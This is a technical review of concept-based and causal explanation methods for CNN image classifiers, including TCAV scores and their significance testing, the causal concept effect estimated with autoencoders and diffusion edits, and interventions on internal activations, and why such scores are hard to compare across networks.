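# Causal and concept-discovery explanations of CNN predictions, and why their scores are hard to compare across networks

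## Concepts inside a CNN and how they are tested

A convolutional neural network (CNN) takes in an image and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Training adjusts the network's weights until the right class usually gets the highest score, but it doesn't produce a readable explanation of how the network computes that score. Concept-based methods aim to explain the score using concepts, which are properties a person can recognise in an image, such as a colour, a texture, an object or part of an object. A typical question is how much stripes matter to the answer "zebra". Much of this work goes back to Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

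### From an image to class scores

A CNN receives an image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers (red, green and blue). The first layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, over this grid. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, so the result is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Each filter produces one map, called a channel. The next layer runs its own filters over the whole stack of maps. Pooling layers between them shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block, so later filters cover more of the original image.

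*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes the output of one layer as a cube of numbers called activations. Two of the cube's axes are positions in the image and the third is the channel. A typical layer might have 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels, which gives 100,352 activations per image. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier common in this literature, the article's visualisations show edges in the early layers and object parts, such as floppy ears, in the later ones. The end of the network turns the last activations into one raw score per class, called a logit. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

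### What a heatmap leaves out

The most common way to explain an image classifier is with a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours each pixel by how strongly it affects the class score. In the simplest version, the colour shows the derivative of the class's logit with respect to that pixel.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image contributed to a prediction, but not which features the network detected there. Many channels can be active at the same position, one for a colour and another for a texture, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out that a heatmap adds them all together. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heatmaps for different bird species usually highlight the head or upper body and look almost identical, so they do not show whether the network used the colour of the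 plumage or the shape of the beak. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) still calls this a fundamental problem with heatmaps.

Kim and colleagues also tested heatmaps on people. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained networks on versions of the data with different proportions of wrong captions. Fifty online workers then used heatmaps to judge whether the photographed object or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The where-and-what argument predicts a better result, since the caption has its own part of the picture and a map of locations should have been enough. However, the study covered only two heatmap techniques of the time, so its result is weak evidence about later ones.

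### Building a concept activation vector

Kim and colleagues define a concept such as "striped" through example images, because no single activation is labelled "striped". They then look for the direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to those images. The procedure has four steps.

1. The analyst collects images that show the concept, say photographs of striped things, and a second set of random images. Together they form a probe dataset, which need not come from the network's training data. Thirty pictures from a search engine sufficed for some of the original experiments.
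2. The analyst picks one layer, runs both sets through the network and records the activations. Flattening the cube into a single long list makes each image a point in a space with one dimension per activation (100,352 of them in the example above).
3. A linear classifier learns to tell the concept points from the random points. "Linear" means that it separates them with a flat boundary.
4. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, on the side of the concept images, is the concept activation vector, or CAV. It is usual to scale it to length 1.

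The weights of the network stay as they were throughout, so the method works on any finished CNN.

A first check is the classifier's accuracy on images held out from its training. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives 80–95% as typical. In the original experiments, colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects became easier to separate in the later layers. High accuracy shows only that the layer encodes the concept. *$\alpha$-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats whether the network uses the concept for its prediction as a separate question. For example, a layer may encode plenty of information about background colour that has no bearing on the class in question.

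A second caution is that a vector may not represent only the concept it is named after. The analyst supplies the word "striped", but the vector picks up whatever distinguishes the two sets of images. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector entangled when it stands for more than its label, for instance for both "striped" and "red". In the original work, Kim and colleagues ranked photographs of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, and pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because CEOs often wear suits. Each CAV is also specific to one layer. Nicolson and colleagues found that vectors for the same concept in two layers do not have the same effect on the output, and they advise building CAVs at several layers before drawing a conclusion about the network.

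### The directional derivative and the TCAV score

To find out whether the network uses the concept, TCAV nudges an image's activations a tiny distance along the CAV and asks whether the class score goes up or down. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations that image $x$ produces at layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit of class $k$, and $v_C^l$ for the CAV of concept $C$. The directional derivative is

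$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon\, v_C^l\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l .$$

A computer evaluates the right-hand side. The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast the logit rises with each activation, and its dot product with the CAV gives how fast the logit rises along the concept's direction.

The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which this derivative is positive. With $X_k$ for the set of images of class $k$,

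$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

Consider a toy layer with two activations and a "striped" CAV of (0.6, 0.8). For one zebra photograph, the gradient is (1.0, 0.5), so the derivative along the CAV is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. If three more zebra photographs give derivatives of 0.2, −0.4 and 0.1, three of the four derivatives are positive and the TCAV score is 3/4 = 0.75. The score would still be 0.75 if the negative derivative were −40, because it depends only on the signs of the derivatives.

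A score near 1 means that a nudge towards the concept raises the class score for nearly every image of the class, and a score near 0 means that it hardly ever does. Around 0.5, the effect has no consistent direction. A score of 0.75 for stripes means that the nudge raises the class score for three quarters of the images, not that stripes make up three quarters of the decision. The score also does not measure how removing the stripes from the photograph would change the prediction. If stripes tend to occur together with another property, a high score for stripes may reflect the other property instead.

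### Testing a score against chance

Any two sets of images will produce a CAV, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They apply a two-sided t-test to the resulting scores, with a Bonferroni correction for multiple hypotheses, and keep the concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. In their GoogLeNet experiments, this test removed a spurious high score that "dotted" had received for zebras at one layer.

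Later descriptions usually replace the fixed value with a control group. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) describes a procedure in which the analyst also trains CAVs to separate one random set from another, collects their TCAV scores, and compares the two groups of scores with the t-test. Scores from random sets should average 0.5.

The control group matters because 500 runs make the plain test very sensitive. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 500 has a standard error of about 0.009, so an average of 0.53 is significantly different from 0.5. A set of meaningless images could well reach that average, because the same images are used in every run and pull the CAV in a similar direction each time.

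In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) tried the t-test on concepts and classes that ought to be unrelated, pairing colours with the class "apron" and textures with "great white shark". Every pair came out significant. They replaced the t-test with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels that mark which images show the concept, refits the vector, and repeats this up to 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the real vector's score. After correction for multiple testing, this gave no false positives. The comparison is imperfect because their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), also measures sensitivity differently, and because they picked the "unrelated" pairs by intuition. GoogLeNet may really use colour to recognise aprons. Still, the t-test seems too weak to rely on alone.

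Chance also affects the size of the score. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that an analyst may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next from the same network and the same concept images. The variance of the CAV falls roughly as one over the number of random images, which they confirmed on several CNNs and on a vision transformer (a newer type of image network). The TCAV score often does not settle in the same way, because some images have a derivative close to zero, and a tiny change in the CAV flips the derivative's sign. A single run is therefore a poor basis for a conclusion, but researchers disagree about the remedy. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random images over several runs and averaging the scores. Schnoor and colleagues would instead use all the images for one CAV and replace the yes-or-no count with a graded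 one, in which a derivative near zero counts as about a half. Their guarantee that this gives no larger variance assumes Gaussian noise in the CAV.

### One image or a whole class

A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the network's behaviour over a whole class. Heatmaps are local, so drawing a conclusion about a class requires looking through many of them. The TCAV score is global. It gives one number for all zebra images and does not show which images went against the trend. Some methods produce both kinds of explanation. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) computes how much a concept contributes to the score of a single image, then averages these contributions over, for example, 200 zebra photographs to get a figure for the class.

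The directional derivative $S_{C,k,l}(x)$ is computed for a single image, but there is reason not to rely on it much as a local explanation. Pfau and colleagues tested it on microscope slides of lymph nodes, where they could change the contrast by 3% and measure how far the prediction moved. TCAV's derivatives put pairs of images in the right order of sensitivity 45% of the time, no better than chance. RCAV, which takes a sizeable step along the CAV and recomputes the output, ordered 92% of pairs correctly. On pictures of clothing with altered textures, the gap was much smaller, with 53% for TCAV and 64% for RCAV. These results come from only two datasets, so they don't settle the question.

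### Naming a concept or discovering it

In the methods described so far, the analyst chooses a concept and then tests its effect. This suits someone with a definite suspicion, such as a doctor who wants to know whether a classifier responds to a particular kind of lesion. But these tests can't reveal concepts the analyst didn't think to include. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) note in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that several named concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the one that drives it is not among those tested.

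Alternatively, a method can find the concepts automatically. *CRAFT* (2022) is one of several methods that extract recurring patterns from a network's activations and then estimate how important each is. Nobody has to guess in advance which concepts matter, but the patterns have no names, so a person has to look at example images and decide what each one shows, if it shows anything nameable. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* also discovers its concepts automatically, then scores them with the same TCAV test used for concepts chosen by hand.

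### The same question for two networks

Both kinds of method were designed to explain one network at a time, but people often have to choose between two networks. Accuracy does not help them choose if it is the same for both. One network may still recognise zebras by their stripes and the other mostly by the savannah behind them, and the second is likely to fail on a zebra in a car park.

The caption experiment comes close to such a comparison. Kim and colleagues trained four networks that differed in how often the captions were wrong. For cucumbers, the TCAV score of the object itself rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did accuracy on photographs without captions, which served as an approximate ground truth. This result is encouraging, but the experimenters had created the difference between the networks and could check it independently, and the design did not keep the networks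 equally accurate. Someone with two finished CNNs usually has only the scores. If both classify 90% of test images correctly, and "striped" gets a TCAV score of 0.9 for zebras in one and 0.7 in the other, that person has to judge from the scores alone which network relies more on stripes.

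## Estimating the causal effect of a named concept by changing the image

A concept can get a high TCAV score without influencing the prediction if it nearly always appears with something that does. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cars and bicycles. Suppose the two have a 0.8 correlation in the training images, but the images are varied enough for the classifier to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Editing the cars out of the bicycle photographs would then barely change the "bicycle" score, but a method that depends on correlation could still name "car" as an explanation for that score.

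This is confounding, where two things occur together in the data and one appears to matter to the network when only the other does. To avoid this, Goyal and colleagues add the concept to an image or remove it, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the output changes. They call the average change the causal concept effect, or CaCE. Goyal, Shalit and Kim (2019) wrote the first version of the paper, and the 2020 revision added two datasets and a different generative model.

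### Selecting images versus changing them

The simplest way to look for a concept's effect is to compare the classifier's average output on images with and without the concept. This comparison can mislead, as an invented set of 100 street photographs shows. Fifty contain a bicycle. Cars appear in 45 of those 50 and in 5 of the others, so the correlation between cars and bicycles is 0.8. Whether or not a car is present, the classifier gives a bicycle probability of 0.9 to every photograph with a bicycle and 0.1 to every photograph without one.

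Of the 50 photographs with a car, 45 contain a bicycle, so their average bicycle probability is (45 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1)/50 = 0.82. For the 50 without a car, it is (5 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.1)/50 = 0.18. The difference of 0.64 looks like a large effect of cars. If someone instead made two copies of each of the 100 photographs, one with a car and one without, both sets would have the same average and the difference would be 0.

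Goyal and colleagues call the difference between the sorted groups ConExp, for conditional expectation:

$$\mathrm{ConExp}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid C=1\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid C=0\big].$$

Here $I$ is an image, $f(I)$ is the classifier's output (such as the probability of one class), $C=1$ means that the concept is present, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images. CaCE differs only in the do-operator:

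$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\big].$$

The do-operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, marks an intervention. $C=1$ selects images that already show the concept, whereas $do(C=1)$ puts the concept into the image whether or not it was there before. A CaCE of 0.3 means that switching the concept on raises the output by 0.3 on average. It is analogous to the average effect of a drug in a trial, with images in place of patients.

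A calculation can sometimes replace the edit. The first version of the paper gives the formula for backdoor adjustment, which compares images that are alike in every other concept:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C_0=c_0)\big]=\sum_{\vec c}\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid C_0=c_0,\;C=\vec c\,\big]\,p(\vec c).$$

$C_0$ is the concept under study, and the sum runs over all combinations $\vec c$ of the other concepts, weighted by how common each combination is. In the invented photographs, the only other concept is the bicycle. Photographs with a bicycle score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, whether or not they contain a car, so the formula gives 0.5 for both settings of "car" and an effect of 0. But the result is correct only if the analyst has labels for everything that shapes the image and is linked to the concept. For real street photographs, that would include the road, the weather, the time of day and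 much else. Goyal and colleagues therefore concentrate on changing the images themselves.

### The structural model and its main assumption

To say what "everything else stays the same" means, Goyal and colleagues write down a structural causal model of where images come from:

$$(C_0,\dots,C_k)=h(\varepsilon_C),\qquad I=g(C_0,\dots,C_k,\varepsilon_I).$$

The function $h$ determines which concepts are present, and $g$, the image-generating process, turns them into pixels. The two $\varepsilon$ terms stand for all remaining random variation. An intervention sets $C_0$ to the chosen value after $h$ has run, keeps the other concepts, and then runs $g$. As a result, whatever made cars and bicycles appear together no longer affects whether the image contains a car.

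The classifier receives only the finished image, and anyone with access to the classifier can run it on a new image, so the uncertainty is in $g$. Pasting a fixed cut-out of a car into a photograph is a different intervention from adding a car with its own shadow and reflections, as it would ordinarily appear in the street. The two may affect the same network differently, so a CaCE value is incomplete without a description of how the images were made. The value also depends on which images are averaged. An analyst interested in a classifier's mistakes could average over only the misclassified images.

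CaCE's model assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail when concepts exclude each other. For example, a street scene can't be changed to "night" while "daylight" stays as it was. The assumption is also questionable when one concept causes another. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) treats a smile as a cause of an open mouth and so changes the two together, whereas CaCE's model would leave the mouth as it was. A classifier that responds only to open mouths would then show an effect of smiling under the first definition but not under CaCE's.

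Both definitions are legitimate, but they measure different effects. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019), published in the same year as CaCE, proposed that an intervention should carry through to the variables it affects. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to classifiers of celebrity faces in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*. They also replace the average change with a probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that switching the concept on would produce the prediction in images that have neither. Their approach suits an analyst who knows how the concepts influence each other. An analyst without that knowledge replaces the assumption that concepts can change alone with an assumed causal graph, and mistakes in the graph carry over into the explanation.

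### Ways to carry out the intervention

An experimenter who controls how the images are generated can compute the effect exactly. A program that draws coloured shapes can redraw each one in another colour, and a program that pastes an object into a scene can produce the same scene without it. The classifier scores both versions of each image, and the average difference between the scores is the true CaCE for that image-generating process.

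For ordinary photographs, Goyal and colleagues approximate $g$ with a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the classifier's own training data. Its encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent vector $z$, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from $z$. The VAE is conditional because both networks also receive the concept label and the class label. Ideally, $z$ then holds only what the labels don't specify, such as position and lighting, so decoding the same $z$ with a new concept label changes only the concept in the image.

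There are two ways to get an estimate from this model.

- The decoder-only estimate (Dec-CaCE) starts from a random $z$. The decoder produces one image with the concept and one without it, using the same $z$ and the same class label. The estimate is the average difference between the classifier's outputs over many such pairs.
- The encoder-decoder estimate (EncDec-CaCE) starts from a real image. The encoder infers its $z$, the decoder produces a version with the concept label flipped, and the classifier's output for this version is compared with its output for the original.

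The encoder-decoder estimate has the advantage of working for a single image or any chosen set. However, it compares a real image with a generated one, so blur and other autoencoder artifacts can be mistaken for an effect of the concept. The decoder-only estimate compares two decoder outputs, so these artifacts should largely cancel out.

Unlike TCAV, neither estimate needs access to the classifier's internals. But both depend on the autoencoder having separated the concept from the things that usually appear with it, and the autoencoder learned from the same confounded data. Given the label "bicycle", it may also draw a car. Goyal and colleagues expect their method to reduce confounding but probably not to remove it.

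For faces, the reference is a second generator, StarGAN. It is a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce convincing pictures by competing with another network trained to tell them from real ones. StarGAN changes hair colour realistically, but its edits are still approximations, not ground truth.

### The coloured bars

Exact control of the concept is possible in a dataset where every image contains a single bar. The class is the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept is its colour, red or green. Goyal and colleagues varied how often each colour appeared with each orientation, trained a classifier on each version, and then flipped the colours in the test images while keeping the bar's position and width fixed. The classifier had three fully connected layers, so it wasn't a CNN.

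| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | True effect | Decoder-only | Encoder-decoder | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the mild 60/40 imbalance, flipping the colour had no effect on the classifier, but ConExp was still 0.21. If the two classes are equally large, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, so a classifier that recognises orientation perfectly and ignores colour will give red bars an average "horizontal" probability 0.20 higher than green bars. The same calculation gives 0.98 for the 99/1 data, where ConExp was 1.00. In these experiments, ConExp could therefore have been approximated from the dataset without running the classifier.

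With the 99/1 imbalance, flipping the colour did change the output, by 0.58 on average, well below the 1.00 that ConExp suggests. The decoder-only estimate was nearly exact at 0.59, but the encoder-decoder estimate was only 0.30. The encoder-decoder method did worst on the 99/50 data, where it estimated 0.04 against a true effect of 0.39. An analyst with only that figure would conclude that the classifier did not use colour. The encoder-decoder estimates may be too low because some of the colour information ended up in $z$, so flipping the label did not fully change the bar.

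The TCAV column uses a different scale, on which 0.5 is neutral. TCAV uses only the signs of the derivatives, so its score does not measure the size of an effect. A weak but consistent effect can score 1.00, so the scores in the lower rows do not contradict the true effects. In a further experiment, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red. The classifier made the same prediction whichever colour the bar had, yet the TCAV score was 1.0. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between colour and class. Another possible explanation is that colour moved the logit slightly in a consistent direction without visibly changing the prediction, and TCAV would detect such a shift.

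### Digits, scenes and faces

Coloured-MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colours partly predict the digit. Each digit has its own average colour, and a smaller spread around that average makes colour a better predictor. The classifier was a ResNet, a deep CNN. Because there were 13 colour categories and ten classes, Goyal and colleagues measured the average absolute change across the ten class probabilities. This average can't exceed 0.2, because the largest possible change moves all the probability from one class to another, which changes two of the ten probabilities by 1.

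At the strongest colour bias, the true effect was 0.094, almost half the maximum. The decoder-only estimate was 0.097, the encoder-decoder estimate 0.099 and ConExp 0.154. Both generative estimates stayed within about 0.005 of the truth at all seven levels of bias. The quality of the autoencoder mattered: one with a convolutional encoder came 8–49% closer to the true effect than one with a fully connected encoder. (Goyal and colleagues also varied the complexity of the classifier.)

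For COCO-Miniplaces, Goyal and colleagues pasted a cut-out object into real scenes at a fixed size and place. A ResNet-50 then classified each scene as a bathroom or a shower. They chose this pair because the two are easy to confuse; with more distinct scenes, the classifiers did not use the object and the true effect was zero. When the object appeared in 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers, the true effect was 0.694. The decoder-only estimate was 0.651, ConExp was 0.841, and the encoder-decoder estimate was 0.345.

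This shortfall doesn't seem inherent in the method. In the first version of the paper, which used a standard conditional VAE and a classifier with different pretraining, the encoder-decoder estimate for the same imbalance was 0.566 against a true effect of 0.611. Accuracy thus depended heavily on the set-up. An analyst with one autoencoder and no known effect to check against can't tell whether an estimate is close to the true effect or well short of it.

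On celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset, the classifier distinguished men from women, and the concept was blonde hair. In data where 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blonde, the StarGAN reference effect was 0.523. The decoder-only estimate was 0.585, the encoder-decoder estimate 0.513 and ConExp 0.752. The encoder-decoder estimate was the closest to the reference at all five levels of bias, an apparent reversal of the earlier results. The close match may partly reflect a shared design, because Goyal and colleagues also computed the reference by comparing each real photograph with an edited version. Any confounding that both generators learned would go unnoticed.

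### Two diagnostic tests

When the true effect is unknown, Goyal and colleagues recommend two checks on the autoencoder. One treats the class label itself as the concept. If the classifier is accurate, turning a 3 into a 7 should strongly affect its output, so a weak effect suggests that the autoencoder has not captured how the label affects the image. On Coloured-MNIST, the average effect was 0.152, fairly close to the maximum of 0.2.

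In the other check, they added a dummy concept to the digit images at random, with a probability of 0.5 regardless of the digit. The concept should have had no effect, and the estimate was 0.003.

A failed test is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a passed test proves little, as Goyal and colleagues say. The dummy concept is independent of everything else, so the autoencoder has no confounding to handle. Changing the class label should have a large effect even if the edit also changes other things. Neither test covers a concept strongly correlated with another, which is the case CaCE was meant for. An autoencoder that always draws a car next to a bicycle could pass both tests. Goyal and colleagues also report the tests only for the coloured digits, where both estimates were already accurate, and not for the bars or the pasted objects, where the encoder-decoder estimate fell far short.

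### Edits with diffusion models

Later work often replaces the autoencoder with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. A common way to edit a photograph is to run this process backwards until only noise is left, then forwards again with a changed description. The pictures are sharper than those from older generators. With a text-to-image model, a written instruction such as "add a collar" may also replace labelling every concept and training a new generator.

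Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, use this to rank attributes by their influence on a classifier. In their method, DiffEx, a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) first proposes a hierarchy of attributes, for example "beard" and then types of beard. An off-the-shelf diffusion editor $g$ applies each attribute $s$ to $N$ sample images $x_i$, and the attribute's score is the average output of the classifier $C$:

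$$f(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C\big(g(x_i,s)\big).$$

Unlike CaCE, this formula does not subtract the output for images without the attribute. If the sample images are the same for every attribute, subtracting the average output for the original images would lower all the scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. But the score alone does not measure the size of the effect.

Some of the classifiers were EfficientNet CNNs. One of them distinguished cats from dogs, and adding a collar to the image significantly raised its score for "dog". Kazimi and colleagues suggest that collars may have been more common on dogs in the training images. This finding is useful because the classifier could mistake a cat wearing a collar for a dog, but it holds only if the edit changed nothing important besides the collar. Fifty people compared pictures before and after editing and rated how well the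 edits were confined to the intended attribute at about 3.2 out of 5, for both birds and faces. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that entangled edits might introduce confounding.

The DiffEx paper also reports that 88% of answers in a user study identified the edited attribute correctly, compared with 76.5% for an older generative method and 53% for heatmaps. But the participants who judged DiffEx could see the attribute's name next to the picture, so the result provides little evidence that the estimated influence is right. A test against a known effect, like the coloured bars, would be more informative.

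Other systems automate more of the process. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that can change one aspect of an image with a text-guided editor and compare the classifier's scores. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model that can process images to list the concepts in a picture, a segmentation model to outline each one, and LaMa, a non-diffusion inpainting model, to fill the outlined area with plausible background. OCCAM measures a concept's effect as the drop in the classifier's confidence in its original answer. The method works for both CNNs, such as ResNet-50, and vision transformers.

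Removing objects is simpler than rewriting a whole image, but it works only for concepts with a clear outline, and it measures only the effect of removing a concept from images that have it. The results are also hard to interpret when outlines overlap. In an example from Russo and colleagues, removing "parrot" or "macaw" causes very large drops, while removing "beak" or "eye" causes small ones. According to an automatically written summary, the classifier relies mainly on the broad categories. But erasing the parrot presumably erases its beak and eyes too, so the larger drop is expected and does not show that the beak is unimportant.

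In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues build the classifier into the diffusion model, so that a user can switch concepts on and off while the model generates the image. The method therefore needs no separate classifier that can handle noisy images. However, it explains the built-in classifier, so it can't be used to explain a CNN that has already been trained.

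### Side effects of editing

Methods that generate better-looking images can still make unintended changes. In preliminary experiments for *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, changing whether a person smiled sometimes made hair or glasses disappear, because of spurious correlations. If a classifier responds to glasses, the estimated effect of smiling will include the effect of removing them.

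The editing procedure can add errors of its own. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, trace one of them to guidance, a standard technique for making an edit stronger. With a guidance weight $\omega$, the model draws images from a distribution proportional to

$$p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^{\omega},$$

where $x$ is the image (at an intermediate stage of noise) and $c$ describes all of its attributes. Suppose $c$ is "smiling, male, young" and only "smiling" is new. A larger $\omega$ makes the smile more pronounced, but it also exaggerates the other two attributes, which ought to stay as they were. Xia and colleagues give the attributes that should change one weight and the attributes that should not change another.

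One experiment changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays and used the AUC of separate classifiers to measure how detectable the other attributes became. AUC describes how well a classifier separates images with an attribute from images without it. For attributes that should have stayed the same, AUC rose by 10.7 points under standard guidance but only 0.6 points with separate weights. The difference shows that confounded data are not the only source of unwanted changes. The method requires attribute labels and a prior decision about which attributes the intervention should affect. The experiments measured the quality of the edits, not the accuracy of a concept effect computed from them.

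*Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that the success of text-guided edits with one representative method depended on the word for the attribute and on the prompt used to turn the original image into noise. Two analysts who choose different synonyms could therefore get different effects from the same network. *Beyond Target Scores* (2026) warns against judging edits only by whether the intended attribute changed, because when attributes are correlated, an editing model can do well on that criterion by changing the correlated ones too. The article is about medical images, and it says that none of the edited images it evaluates should count as causal counterfactuals.

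Several recent studies check each edit before using it. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) outlines the target object automatically and measures whether the changes stay mostly within the outline, after correcting for small shifts in the picture. *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* (2026) uses a vision-language model to reject edits that look unrealistic, alter the wrong area or no longer show the same place. Such checks can catch unintended changes such as a missing pair of glasses, but they are less suited to concepts such as lighting, which affect the whole image. A realistic edit in the right place can also still change two correlated properties.

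Even a clean edit may change the score simply because an editor has processed the image. The scoring model in *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* was not tuned on edited images, so the study uses changes in its scores only to rank edits. One remedy is a no-op control, in which the editor reconstructs the image without changing the concept. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses this control for models that answer questions about images. It could also help with the encoder-decoder version of CaCE, because both compared images would then have gone through the generator. The control makes it less likely that editing artefacts explain the average result, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular edit is sound. In a manual audit of 141 examples from *Counterfactual Tests*, 87.9% of the edits and the accompanying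 descriptions of what had changed were correct.

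## Estimating causal effects by changing the network's internal state

An analyst can avoid the side effects of image editing by leaving the photograph unchanged and editing the values the network computes from it. The analyst finds a variable that stands for the concept, changes it, and runs the remaining layers to get a new output. If switching off a "crest" variable lowers the "cardinal" probability from 0.9 to 0.4, the variable contributed 0.5 to that prediction.

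This approach has the advantage of not needing an image generator, unlike the CaCE method of Goyal and colleagues and the framework of Bjøru and colleagues. Inside the network, every step from the changed variable to the class score is a known calculation that a computer can rerun.

In exchange, the analyst has to assume that the internal variable represents the concept. In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) found that this assumption failed for a ResNet-18 that classifies places. Other researchers had trained concept classifiers on the network's last hidden layer, and the ones for "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" all gave their highest outputs for pictures of dirt fields, such as a horse racetrack. Switching off the "elephant" variable in this network would have a well-defined effect on the output, but it would probably be the effect of bare earth rather than of elephants.

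### A causal graph over extracted concepts

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, took their variables from the network and named them afterwards. They had two reasons for not editing single activations. First, a single activation has no special status. If two layers are inserted into a network and the second exactly undoes the first, the output stays the same for every image, but the activations between the two layers can be almost any mixture of the old ones. Second, activations normally vary together, so changing one alone may produce a combination that no image could produce.

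They therefore train autoencoders, which compress a layer's activations $a$ into a code $c(a)$ and rebuild them as $d(c(a))$. The code is a small stack of maps, each of which is a candidate concept. Two losses measure how good the reconstruction is:

$$L_{\text{shallow}}=\big|d(c(a))-a\big|_1,\qquad L_{\text{deep}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(r(a)\,\big\|\,r(d(c(a)))\big).$$

Here $r$ is the rest of the network, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the class probabilities are the same before and after rebuilding. The deep loss has much more weight, so the rebuilt activations may differ from the originals as long as the prediction stays the same. Other loss terms favour sparse, smooth maps, which are meant to be easier for people to interpret.

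With autoencoders in place at several layers, the procedure continues as follows.

1. Run a set of images through the network and set each map to zero with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. Record what happens to the maps in later layers and to the output.
2. Discard maps that hardly vary. Average each remaining map over its positions and sort the averages into two bins, low and high.
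3. Fit a Bayesian network, which is a graph that gives the probability of each variable's values given the variables pointing to it. The order of the layers is known, so each variable depends only on those in the layer before.
4. Use the fitted graph to calculate how much each variable affects the output.

The effect of setting variable $X_i$ to the value $x_i$ on an outcome $x_j$ is

$$\mathrm{Effect}(x_i\to x_j,Z)=P\big(x_j\mid do(x_i),Z_{X_i}\big)-P\big(x_j\mid Z_{X_i}\big),$$

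where $Z$ is everything observed about the case and $Z_{X_i}$ is the part of it that does not lie downstream of $X_i$. The expected causal effect averages this over the values of $X_i$, weighted by how probable each value is given $Z$. CaCE compares "present" with "absent", whereas this formula compares an intervention with no intervention, which puts the results on a different scale. Suppose a variable is high for half of all images, and the network answers "pedestrian" with probability 0.9 when it is high and 0.1 when it is low. The overall probability is 0.5, so setting the variable to high adds 0.4 and setting it to low subtracts 0.4. If all we know about an image is that the network answered "pedestrian", the variable was high with probability 0.9, and the expected effect is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32. The present-minus-absent difference would be 0.8.

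Harradon and colleagues applied the method to a VGG16 CNN trained on the Inria pedestrian dataset. The largest expected effect was 0.175, for a map in the deepest layer they examined, which the paper does not name. A map that followed a person's outline came second with 0.097. A map that picked out feet had an effect of 0.0007. Harradon and colleagues suggest that visible feet may not matter much to the classification.

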